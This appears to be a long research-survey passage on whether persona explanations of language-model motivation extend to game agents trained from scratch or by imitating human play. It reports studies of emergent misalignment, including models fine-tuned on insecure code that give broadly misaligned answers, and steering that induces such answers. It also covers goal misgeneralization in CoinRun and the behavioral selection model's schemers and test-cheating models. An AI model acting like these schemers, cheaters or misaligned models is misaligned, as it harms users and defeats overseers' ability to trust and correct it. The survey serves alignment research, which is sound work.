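*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tests the persona account's claim about timing. It studies OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of pretraining. Early copies cannot follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue stories. For example, a prompt might describe Alex, who intends to cause harm, and leave the model to write what he would do with a neighbor's lost wallet.

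Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The vector for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while the one for humor was barely usable by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, and the researchers conclude that post-training inherits these directions rather than rebuilding them. This may understate how much the directions change, since the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The part that lasted was still enough to have an effect.

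*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests whether fine-tuning on bad advice uses such directions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read each response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical both times, any difference in activations came from the description.

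The paper compares the main directions of this difference in four subject areas, including code and sports. Their average overlap was 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions. Only about 18 percent of what they shared overlapped with directions for writing style. Adding the shared directions to a model without the harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

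There is also some evidence from the start of fine-tuning. The first update on insecure code shifted the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the same code presented as educational. But an update on harmless chat shifted it more than either, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to how malicious the training data looks.

Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior it was being trained on. The misaligned answers may have disappeared because the block kept that behavior from spreading, or because the model never learned it at all. The strengthening experiment does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the directions can cause broad misalignment.

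### Four tests for a persona

A representation that supports a persona explanation should pass four tests.

| Test | Agents trained from scratch | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Did it exist before the training to be explained? | No, it formed during that training | Yes for persona vectors; the reckless-speaker directions preceded fine-tuning but may come from post-training |
| Does it also respond to other agents? | The maze and Sokoban contain none; the evidence from Leela is weak | Yes |
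| Does it connect several traits? | Not shown; Leela's caution comes closest | Partly |
| Does changing it change behavior? | Yes, though often only in part | Yes |

Changing behavior is the easiest test to pass. Edits reliably send an agent the long way around a Sokoban level, and Askin and colleagues steered even a network that had learned only meaningless symbols. Successful steering shows that a network uses some information, but the other tests are needed to tell whether that information concerns a character.

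Agents trained from scratch fail the test of prior existence almost by definition. Bush and colleagues followed their agent through its first 50 million steps and found that its plans became readable at about the time it began to benefit from extra computation. But if someone retrained the mouse to avoid cheese, the channels that track cheese would already exist, and the new training would probably reuse them. Reuse is therefore not unique to language models, but a persona explanation requires the network to reuse a model of a character rather than a map of where the cheese is.

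Game agents and language models contrast most strongly in how they represent other agents. A language model evidently uses some of the same machinery to represent what others are like and to determine how the Assistant behaves. In the pretraining study, a vector for evil derived from text about Alex, a character in a story, changed how the Assistant answered questions. Marks and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), who similarly found that features for secrecy and sarcasm were active on text in which people showed those traits and produced the same traits in the Assistant.

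Leela is the only game agent here with an opponent. Cruz could decode the opponent's expected replies from Leela's activations, but found no significant direct effect on Leela's choice when he altered the squares involved. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Even a clear effect would not show that Leela stores a range of characters, because it trained against versions of itself, which did little to reward distinguishing one kind of player from another.

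The evidence that language models connect several traits is less complete than the name "persona vector" suggests. Each vector stands for one trait because researchers specified one trait when extracting it. Finding a vector for evil doesn't show that the model connects evil with rudeness or dishonesty. The toxic persona feature is better evidence because strengthening it affects many kinds of answer. The reckless-speaker directions are also better evidence because several subjects share them. But a general notion of badness could produce both results.

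In Leela, steering toward less safety and more aggression helped on all four measures of caution that Sandmann and colleagues studied. However, they steered on each measure separately, and all four concern threats or king safety. These are linked in chess because of how the game works, so a network could learn the link without representing a cautious player.

The two kinds of network also share a similarity that the table does not show. Editing the mouse's channels seems to change where the network represents the cheese as being, not how strongly the agent pursues it. If the persona account is right, adding a persona vector similarly changes what kind of speaker the network represents the Assistant as being. Both edits would then change the network's representation of its situation, and the rest of the network would respond as it was trained to. In the language model, that representation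 includes a character, and the model learned in pretraining to predict what such a character would do.

### What researchers may have missed

Marks and colleagues treat the reuse of traits from pretraining as support for their model, since post-training could in principle have built an Assistant with new representations. They acknowledge that reused representations may simply be easier to find, and the methods give good reason to worry about this. The persona vector method starts with a trait that people can name and that a model can act out on request. Wang and colleagues started with changes in the network, a more open search, but their autoencoder had learned its features from activations on pretraining text. A motive that arose only in post-training might match none of those features, and no one would think to ask a model to act it out.

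Research on game agents gives some idea of how much a search can miss. Mini and colleagues knew what they were looking for, in a network thousands of times smaller than a large language model, and still did not find everything that tracks the cheese. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in their Sokoban network. Leela's lost solutions add another difficulty, because researchers could correctly identify a process inside the network, show that it affects the output, and still predict the wrong move. A language model could likewise contain a well-understood Assistant persona and something else that sometimes overrides it. Finding many traits that come from human text is good evidence that personas affect what assistants do, but much weaker evidence that nothing else does.

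## Agents that learned from human play but not from text

Chatbots learned from people and from language, while maze agents learned from neither. Some game-playing agents learned by copying thousands or millions of human players, without reading anything those players wrote. If such an agent has a repertoire of personas, then imitating many different people is enough to produce a repertoire, even without language.

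### From speakers to players

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona as what persists across one speaker's documents, above all the speaker's values. Most of this definition works without language. In game records, a persona is whatever persists across one player's games, such as their strength, preferred openings and readiness to attack. Values are harder to apply to games, since almost everyone who plays chess is trying to win.

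A network that predicts moves has a reason to estimate such characteristics. Let *g* be the game so far, *m* the next move and *k* the kind of player. If the position and the kind of player together determine how likely each move is, then

P(*m* | *g*) = Σₖ P(*m* | position, *k*) · P(*k* | *g*).

Suppose strong players find the best move 60 percent of the time and weak players 30 percent. If a player is equally likely to be strong or weak, a network predicting that player's moves should give the best move a probability of 45 percent. If the earlier moves show that the player is strong, it should raise this to 60 percent. Estimating a player's strength helps a network that sees one game at a time, without names, only if players differ and their differences show within a single game. An agent that learns by playing itself, as Leela did, has much less to estimate.

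### Skill in a chess network

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained the kind of network that underlies chatbots only on chess games, using 16 million human games from the website Lichess written as strings of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The network started from random weights and learned to predict the next character, without access to the rules or the players' ratings. The larger of two versions, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. All 100 games in a sample of its play had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it was not reciting games.

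Karvonen then trained a probe to predict from the network's activations whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on a network with random weights. Training had therefore made information about skill much easier to extract, although the input did not include it explicitly.

To test whether the network used this information, he averaged its activations over 2,000 games by highly rated players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by low-rated players. He then added this skill vector to the network's activations, or subtracted it, while the network played against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. The table gives the larger network's win rates in percent, counting a draw as half a win.

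| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The second row is more informative. Adding the skill vector recovered half of the lost win rate, so the network must have had ability that it was not using, although strange positions may also be harder for it. Karvonen suggests that the network inferred from the random moves that the players were weak, and continued the game as weak players would. His probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. The equation above shows why this could happen. If each random move is one and a half times as likely from a weak player as from a strong one, and the moves are treated as independent evidence, ten of them raise the odds of a weak player from even to about 58 to 1.

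This resembles a language model that is given old bird names and answers as if it were the nineteenth century. Both networks continue their input in the style of whoever seems to have produced it. Chatbot developers use post-training to attach the Assistant to one persona, a step that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* calls persona binding. Karvonen's network had no such step, so the earlier moves in a game determined how well it played.

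The skill vector may represent the level of the game rather than the skill of one player. Online matchmaking usually pairs people of similar strength, so a probe for White's rating cannot show whether the network keeps separate estimates for the two sides. Karvonen also did no reward training, so his experiments don't test whether a reward for winning would push the network toward the high-skill end. It might, since shifting the network's activations along a single direction already improves its play.

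### Human games as a starting point in Go and StarCraft

AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, combined imitation with reward. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes how AlphaGo's networks learned first from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play. According to Google DeepMind (2017), it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion.

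The two programs also differed in design, so the score doesn't isolate the contribution of human games. It does show that a program can master Go without them. Even a game between two random players has a winner, so reward can guide learning from the start. The score measures only playing strength, so it doesn't show whether AlphaGo's networks distinguished one kind of expert from another, or whether self-play preserved any such distinction.

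AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, made more use of the variety in human play. Players gather resources, build an army and fight, and they can open the game in many ways. According to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent, a restriction that removed much of the variation in skill. An earlier collection, described in *StarCraft II* (2017), ranged from casual players to professionals, with less than 1 percent of games at the high "Masters" level.

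AlphaStar kept the variation in human strategy by making the strategy an input to its policy. The policy has the form π(*a* | *s*, *z*), where *a* is the action, *s* is the situation and *z* is a summary of a strategy sampled from human data (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The summary includes, for example, the first 20 buildings and units a player built. The same network can therefore open differently when given a different *z*.

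In January, Google DeepMind (2019) reported that a StarCraft II agent trained only to imitate human players beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95 percent of games. DeepMind then trained a league of such agents against one another for reward. In October, Google DeepMind (2019) reported that the resulting agent, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8 percent of active players.

During this stage, a penalty discouraged the agents from departing too far from the imitation policy. It was meant to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity", as quoted in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). The developers evidently expected reward alone to reduce the range of strategies. In a much smaller project, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), the agent trained without such a penalty developed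 the most unusual strategy of the three agents, presumably because the penalty was absent, though three agents are too few to establish the cause.

A *z* describes what somebody did in one game, and the same person may open differently in the next. By the definition in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a *z* is a plan rather than a persona. *TStarBot-X* (2020) likewise sorts human games by strategy, fine-tuning an imitation agent separately on each of six sets of replays. Each set features one unit or strategy, such as an early attack with workers. An agent trained on the worker-attack replays learns how people carry out that attack, but it doesn't need to learn what else those people tend to do.

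### A Minecraft agent before and after reward

Minecraft players have more varied purposes, because the game lets them gather materials, build, hunt or explore. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web. The videos do not record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play while software recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. They then used this network to label the web videos with actions, and trained a second network, the agent, to predict each action from the frames up to that point.

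The researchers found videos with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners", so the data included guides, tutorials and the first episodes of long series. They rejected videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned multiplayer games. The training data therefore covered a broad range of what people do in Minecraft but little of how they treat each other.

Before any reward training, the agent cut down trees, made planks, hunted animals, ate mushrooms, killed zombies and took items from village chests. It did many of these things rarely. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the hired players made 5.44.

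Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent on videos of players starting a new world. It made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but the researchers saw no new behaviors. The fine-tuning made some existing behaviors more common, much as persona explanations suppose that post-training makes one existing character more prominent.

Next they rewarded agents for obtaining each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, within ten minutes of play. An agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably, because reward could not strengthen a behavior that almost never occurred. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and an agent that attacked at random half the time would manage this about once in a billion billion attempts.

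The agent that had learned from videos, including those of new worlds, obtained an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Human players with the same objective obtained an iron pickaxe 57 percent of the time and a diamond pickaxe 12 percent of the time. The two agents received the same reward, so their results differed because of what one of them had learned from human play. This fits a persona explanation in one respect, since the outcome depends on a repertoire that existed before reward training. But that repertoire consists of skills, and the result can be explained without assuming that the agent had a model of different players.

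Reward training could also make the agent lose skills it had learned from human play. The main experiments penalized the agent for departing from its earlier policy. Without this penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think the agent lost skills needed later, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while reward was still improving the earlier ones.

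The network may have learned something about players' aims. Baker and colleagues note that predicting a person's next action involves inferring their intent from what they have already done. For example, earlier frames may help predict whether someone who has just gathered wood will build a house or make tools. But the researchers did not look for representations of intent, and they could not ask the agent to perform a particular task. In preliminary experiments, an agent that also received transcripts of what players said in the videos became weakly steerable, but its training then included language.

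### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Human play mattered in the Minecraft experiments because it made the reward reachable, and it also matters in Diplomacy because the other players are people. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player can hardly succeed without help from others. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through moves. Many conventions for cooperating are possible, and agents that learn only from each other may settle on ones that people do not use.

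In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate human play in more than 150,000 games, then trained it further with rewards in self-play. The self-play version did better among similar agents but worse among agents that imitate people.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that starting from human play does not prevent an agent from drifting away from it, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They tested how often each agent's most likely move matched what people had done in about 630 games held out from training. An agent called DORA, which started from random weights, moved away from human play as training continued, and an agent that used the same method but started by imitating people did too.

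Their own agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play with a penalty, of strength *λ*, for departing from a fixed policy that imitates human moves. A player with a low *λ* departs from that policy more freely to gain a better score. The method draws a *λ* at random for each player when it predicts what everyone will do, and the researchers call these values player "types". Diplodocus itself usually plays with a low *λ*.

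These types are very limited because they differ only in how closely they follow the same imitation policy. None of them represents a player who keeps alliances or one who takes revenge.

The method still worked well with people. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 players who completed at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Its lead over DORA was much larger, which suggests that staying close to human conventions helped, although the agents also differed in other ways.

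### Personas supplied in words

A designer can also describe characters in words and use rewards to train an agent to act them out. Hong (2026) did this in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* for non-player characters, the computer-controlled characters in a game. Hong combined 15 personality profiles with 20 occupations to produce 300 short descriptions. A pretrained language model turns each description into 1,024 numbers, and a small trainable layer reduces these to 64. A single policy receives those 64 numbers and the state of the game at every step.

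In the main experiment, four characters live on a 6-by-6 grid and choose among 20 actions, such as eating slowly or resting alone. They earn reward for meeting their needs and a bonus for actions that suit their described personality. A further training term encourages behavior that reveals which description produced it. For a path *τ* and a persona *p*, the term is

*L* = −log [exp(sim(*g*(*τ*), *e*ₚ)/*T*) / Σₚ′ exp(sim(*g*(*τ*), *e*ₚ′)/*T*)],

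where *g*(*τ*) is a second network's summary of the path, *e*ₚ contains the 64 numbers for the persona, sim measures similarity and *T* is a constant. The loss is small only when the path matches its own persona better than the others in the batch.

With this term, an automatic classifier identified the right persona 17.0 percent of the time from 60 that were absent from training, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. When Hong removed the term, the average reward rose from 104.1 to 118.4 and identification fell to chance. The characters still received their descriptions, and the reward still included a bonus for acting in character, but they earned more by behaving in ways that no longer revealed their personas.

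Hong found a similar pattern in three social dilemma games. Without the extra term, different descriptions still led to different actions, but a network could not match the resulting paths to the descriptions. These results may exaggerate how much removing the term hurts matching, because the term also trains the network that does the matching.

People recognized the characters only some of the time. Thirty participants read lists of actions from the grid world and chose which of two descriptions had produced each list. They were right in 612 of 900 judgments, or 68 percent. For 5 of the 30 lists, fewer than 40 percent of participants chose correctly.

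The range of characters here comes from Hong, who specified which personalities suit which actions, and from the language model, which determined which descriptions count as similar. The model's original numbers for the descriptions reflected occupation more than personality. In one test with new descriptions, some characters behaved like the training characters with the closest occupation rather than showing the personality described. An association learned from text affected behavior in a game without text, but only because the policy received the language model's output.

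Game researchers also use "procedural persona" to mean a hand-written utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. An agent tries to maximize the score so that designers can see how a certain kind of player might approach a level. This requires neither language nor imitation. In *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics* (2018), the designer writes these functions. The personas in *Playtesting* (2021) include a Monster Killer, a Treasure Collector and a Completionist, but all three performed the same set of actions without an added method for exploring. Their names describe the goals the designer wanted the agents to pursue, which the agents did not learn from anyone's behavior.

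### Skill and style without clear values

The chess network is the best candidate for a repertoire learned from play alone. It can continue a game at different skill levels and estimate the level from the moves, and changing that estimate changes how well it plays. However, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* treats values as essential to a persona, and the skill vector does not include them, since a strong player and a weak one may want exactly the same thing. AlphaStar's strategies and the Minecraft agent's skills do not include values either.

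Bakhtin and colleagues gave three experts anonymized Diplomacy games by each agent, and the experts described the agents as if they had motives. One called the high-*λ* version of Diplodocus "boring" and said it seemed "very much in it for itself", while another chose it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. One expert called the low-*λ* version's play "exceptional", and another called it "very weak".

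The experts described DORA in similar terms. One thought it seemed to invite its own demise, and another said it had a habit of annoying other players. DORA learned without human data, so it could not have picked up these habits by imitating people. Experts can evidently see a character in an agent's moves even when the agent did not learn one from humans.

The lack of evidence for values may have more to do with what the data cover than with the absence of language. One person can write about work, family and politics, and will often state motives outright. Records of chess games show people in one activity with one agreed aim. Modeling what else a player cares about would do little to help a network trained on these records, and if a network did model it, researchers would have little to look for.

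Human Diplomacy games are more promising, because players can keep or betray an alliance when either choice might serve them. Researchers could test whether a network trained to predict these games uses a player's betrayal of one ally to predict how that player later treats another, after controlling for skill and position. They could then reward the network for betraying allies in one region of the map and see whether it also becomes less loyal elsewhere. If it did, and if the effect depended on how strongly betrayal in one region was correlated with betrayal elsewhere among the human players, the network would have learned from moves alone something closer to a motive than any of these experiments has found.

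## Whether one theory of learned motivation covers both kinds of system

Karvonen's chess network learned to distinguish strong players from weak ones without reading any prose, but the CoinRun and maze agents had no players to distinguish. The persona account would have to become more general to cover these agents. One way is to broaden the word "persona" until it fits any agent with steady habits. Another is to treat persona selection as one example of a broader process, in which reward reshapes whatever tendencies a network already has.

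### Calling any stable disposition a persona

*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, a post about the motives of language models, defines a persona as a model's "relatively stable motivational profile across contexts". This definition is thin enough that a system can meet it without a repertoire of characters, training on text or a model of any person. The CoinRun agent meets it because it ran right in level after level, whether or not that took it to the coin.

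But calling this tendency a persona doesn't help to explain it. The original account predicts that the character can be found before fine-tuning begins, that training a model on old bird names will also lead it to give old political facts, and that training on insecure code will have different effects depending on whether users asked for that code. None of these predictions has a counterpart in CoinRun, so widening the definition of a persona to include the agent loses what made the account informative.

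If a persona is just a stable disposition, the CoinRun agent has a clearer one than GPT-4o, which is odd because persona explanations are supposed to explain the language model. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only about a fifth of the time, and how often it did so depended on the format of the question.

A defender could reply that the language model has a stable motive that it doesn't always express. That may be true, but showing it would take evidence beyond the behavior. The post that offers the definition similarly treats persona selection as a good first approximation, then raises the question of which drives, values and priorities underlie the persona, because two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input while pursuing different objectives. The CoinRun agent's behavior didn't show which objective it was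 pursuing until researchers moved the coin. The thin definition reasonably names what a theory of motivation should explain in either kind of system, but it is not itself such a theory.

### A starting distribution reshaped by reward

The other way to generalize keeps the idea of selection and drops the requirement that the candidates be characters. It draws on a mathematical result about language models. Developers who train a language model by reward often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Let *π*₀(*x*) be the probability that the starting model produces output *x*, *π*(*x*) the probability after training, and *r*(*x*) the reward. Training then tries to maximize

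*J*(*π*) = Σ *π*(*x*) · *r*(*x*) − *β* · *D*(*π*, *π*₀), where *D*(*π*, *π*₀) = Σ *π*(*x*) · log(*π*(*x*)/*π*₀(*x*)).

The quantity *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The constant *β* sets how strongly divergence is penalized.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible policy under this objective is

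*π*\*(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can move the reward inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into

*J*(*π*) = *β* log *Z* − *β* · *D*(*π*, *π*\*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second term is smallest when *π* equals *π*\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for an agent's whole path through its environment, so *x* can be a series of moves or a text.

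The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(*r*/*β*) as the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while under a weak one the reward is close to conclusive evidence.

Now suppose that the same rule governed goals. An agent has either the intended goal or a proxy, keeps it in every level, and each goal counts according to the average reward it earns. If the proxy starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favor, and the intended goal earns Δ more reward on average, training changes the odds to

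9 · exp(−Δ/*β*).

The table uses invented numbers, with *β* = 0.01.

| Average advantage of the intended goal (Δ) | exp(−Δ/*β*) | Odds for the proxy | Probability of the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 0.135 | 1.22 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.45 to 1 | 31% |

The first row corresponds to the original CoinRun levels, where both goals earn the same reward and training does not change the starting preference. If reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, an advantage of 0.02 could arise because the proxy earns no reward in 2 percent of the levels, where the other goal earns 1, and matches the other goal in the rest. The two goals become equally likely at an advantage of *β* · log 9, or about 0.022.

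The same calculation applies if the candidates are a careless Assistant and a malicious one. Only the source of the starting odds differs, so persona selection would be the version of the scheme in which those odds come from text written by humans.

### Why the formula is only an analogy for training from scratch

Korbak and colleagues assume a pretrained starting model and a penalty for leaving it. An agent trained from scratch starts with more or less random moves, and its trainers have no reason to keep it close to them. If they did penalize it for departing from random play, they would in effect be rewarding unpredictability. When *π*₀ gives each of *N* possible outputs the same probability,

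*D*(*π*, *π*₀) = log *N* − *H*(*π*),

where *H*(*π*) is the entropy of the agent's policy. Some training methods do include a bonus for entropy, so a version of the formula can apply to them. But purely random play is no source for a 9-to-1 preference for running right over seeking the coin.

Korbak and colleagues point out that without any penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on the outputs that tie for it. In the original CoinRun levels, the two goals earn the same reward, so the objective doesn't determine how the policy divides its probability between them.

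The formula also describes the best policy rather than the one that training finds. According to the formula, a behavior that starts with a probability of one in a billion billion becomes more likely than not once its reward advantage exceeds about 41*β*, which is 0.41 in the example above. But an agent that learns from its own attempts would almost never try the behavior, so the reward could not strengthen it. The Minecraft agent that started from random weights had this problem with collecting logs.

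A further gap, between outputs and goals, also affects language models. Suppose the coin has moved in 2 percent of the training levels. In those levels, a reward of 1 for reaching the coin multiplies the probability of going to it by exp(100), or about 10⁴³. In the other levels, nothing changes. Taken literally, the formula is consistent with an agent that runs right unless doing so would miss the coin. It predicts no change for levels outside training. The table gave a different answer because it assumed that an agent has one goal and applies it everywhere.

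That assumption needs its own justification, and so does its counterpart for language models. The formula alone doesn't explain why training on bird names should change answers about the number of states. The explanation also requires that the network use the same representation of the speaker in both cases. The persona account adds this requirement for language models, and in maze agents, shared features such as shape and color similarly connect one case to another.

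Elliott and colleagues' idealized learner is a closer counterpart for agents trained from scratch. It weighs a policy's average regret *G* against its complexity *λ*, at a cost of *n* · *G* + *λ* · log *n* after *n* episodes. If the learner gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(−cost), the odds of a simple policy (*G*₁, *λ*₁) against a more complex one (*G*₂, *λ*₂) are

*n*^(*λ*₂ − *λ*₁) · exp(−*n* · (*G*₁ − *G*₂)).

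The exponential resembles exp(−Δ/*β*), with 1/*n* in place of *β*, so longer training acts like a weaker penalty. The factor in front of it gives more weight to simple policies, whereas Korbak and colleagues' formula for language models gives more weight to policies that resemble the starting model. If both goals earn the same reward, this learner should increasingly favor the simpler one as training goes on, while their formula leaves the odds unchanged.

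Even for language models, the formula is an idealization. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues describe their account as preliminary and say it offers limited guidance for choosing training settings.

### What pretraining puts in place of simplicity

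If the scheme is roughly right, maze agents and chatbots differ mainly in their starting odds. In *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock describes this difference using a Garrabrant inductor, a theoretical learner that works like a betting market. Programs called traders bet on whether statements will turn out to be true. More complex traders start with less money. Traders that predict well gain money and come to dominate the market's forecasts.

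A new inductor therefore has a simplicity prior, meaning that it favors the simplest rules that fit what it has seen. After long training on human text, most of the money belongs to traders with complicated strategies that predict what people write, and traders that predict nonsense have lost theirs. If someone then fine-tunes the inductor on a few helpful replies, money moves between traders that are already rich, such as those that predict a cheerful reply and those that predict a grumpy one. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out a complicated, humanlike pattern after only a few examples.

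This would help to explain why broad misalignment can be an easy solution for a language model. Suppose that a simplicity prior halves a rule's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If "write insecure code, praise dictators and recommend dangerous medicines" takes ten more bits than "write insecure code", it starts out about a thousand times less likely. But in a network that can already simulate a malicious speaker, one change to what it represents about the speaker produces all three behaviors, so the broad rule could be as easy to learn as the narrow one, or easier.

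The CoinRun agent is more like the new inductor, and running right is plausibly a simpler rule than finding the coin and working out how to reach it. But how simple a rule is depends on the network and its input. For example, extra grids for the dish made maze agents more likely to pursue it. Brown and Young's latent policy gradients use measured saliences instead of a general notion of simplicity.

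Bostock concedes that the market analogy is incomplete. A language model has one set of weights rather than separate traders, and its parts share information. Prolonged reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning also rewards ways of generating and comparing answers that have little to do with personas, and it introduces its own biases.

Marks and colleagues suspect that even ordinary fine-tuning does more than reweight what pretraining provided. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one, and had the model continue the user's words. In one example, it predicted the side that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other side 1 percent. The pretrained version typically gave each side about 50 percent. If fine-tuning had only changed the model's predictions about the Assistant, it should still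 have predicted a fair coin. One possible explanation they suggest is that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text.

Some studies have also found a small share of features, under 1 percent in one case, that exist only after post-training. The evidence on skills is mixed. Language models struggle to learn unfamiliar ciphers in post-training, but small ones fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appear to acquire new abilities. A prior based on human behavior is therefore a good starting point for predicting what a language model will do, but it doesn't limit what training can produce.

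### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory as an account of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes the theory as treating values as influences on decisions, called shards, that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit. Repeated often enough, this produces a lasting tendency to seek out the friend. The theory explains this without characters or a single overall goal. An overview titled *Shard Theory* applies it to artificial reinforcement learners as well as people, which makes it a candidate for a general theory.

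In CoinRun, the agent received reward after running right, avoiding hazards and approaching a coin beside a wall. Shard theory predicts that training will strengthen several of these responses, each in the situations where it led to reward, and that the agent need not care about reward itself. However, the theory could not have been used before the test to predict whether running right or approaching the coin would be stronger, because both preceded every reward.

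The cheese-seeking mouse fits the theory better. Mini and colleagues, including Turner, found partly separate tendencies to move toward the cheese and toward the corner, and the influence of each varied with the maze. Shard theorists also expect an agent's final values to depend heavily on the path that training takes, and the evidence on this point is less favorable. Brown and Young found that values from an earlier stage persisted, but the order of the stages explained little of the variation in their agents' preferences.

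For insecure code, the theory most naturally predicts a habit that is strongest in situations resembling the training tasks. The fine-tuned models did give more misaligned answers when asked to format their replies as Python code. The theory can also accommodate the finding that training was harmless when the prompts requested insecure code, since the habit might become active only after a request. But it gives no reason to expect a model trained on unrequested flaws to say that AI should enslave humans. It predicts this only if we add the assumption that the training strengthens something the network also uses to represent malicious people.

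*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* points out a more basic weakness, which is that shard theory has no way to quantify its concepts. This makes any particular shard explanation hard to disprove.

### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) starts from the consequences of behavior. It applies to cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside a system drives its actions, and asks which of them act during training in ways that cause training to keep them. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could succeed:

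- Fitness-seekers want to keep their influence through deployment, or want something close to it, such as reward, for its own sake.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges pursue a collection of proxies that happened to work in training.

All three can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. For example, a model that cheats on a programming test to get a high score may find new ways to cheat in new situations, which is less likely for a model that has only learned to write the expected test results into its code.

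The CoinRun agent saw one screen at a time and had no memory, so it could hardly have schemed about deployment. The obvious description of its motivation is a kludge. The model predicts that the agent will earn reward in the training levels and that its behavior may change when the test levels differ. It also predicts that the agent will go for the coin more often if running right sometimes fails in training. These predictions were all correct, but the model does not predict the most important result, that an agent trained on the original levels would run past the coin.

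Training on insecure code leads to a similar result. A habit of leaving flaws in code, a belief that the user wants flaws and a general wish to do harm would all reproduce the training examples. The behavioral selection model predicts that fine-tuning will teach the model to write insecure code and implies that its other behavior will depend on the motive, but it doesn't predict the motive from the examples alone. The persona account is meant to predict the motive from the kind of person who would write such code unasked, so the two are more complementary than competing.

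The follow-up also names influences that the behavioral selection model leaves out. Reflection and deliberation might be the main source of AI motives, and AI systems that communicate and remember more could develop motives through something like human culture. Neither process could affect a CoinRun agent. If these processes matter in language models, a theory based only on training would explain less of a language model's motives than of a game agent's.

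### Learned optimization

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether training has produced a network that itself searches for ways to meet some objective. Their account predicts that if a network trained on CoinRun does search, it may skillfully pursue something that coincided with the coin during training. The account doesn't establish whether the network searches or which objective it has.

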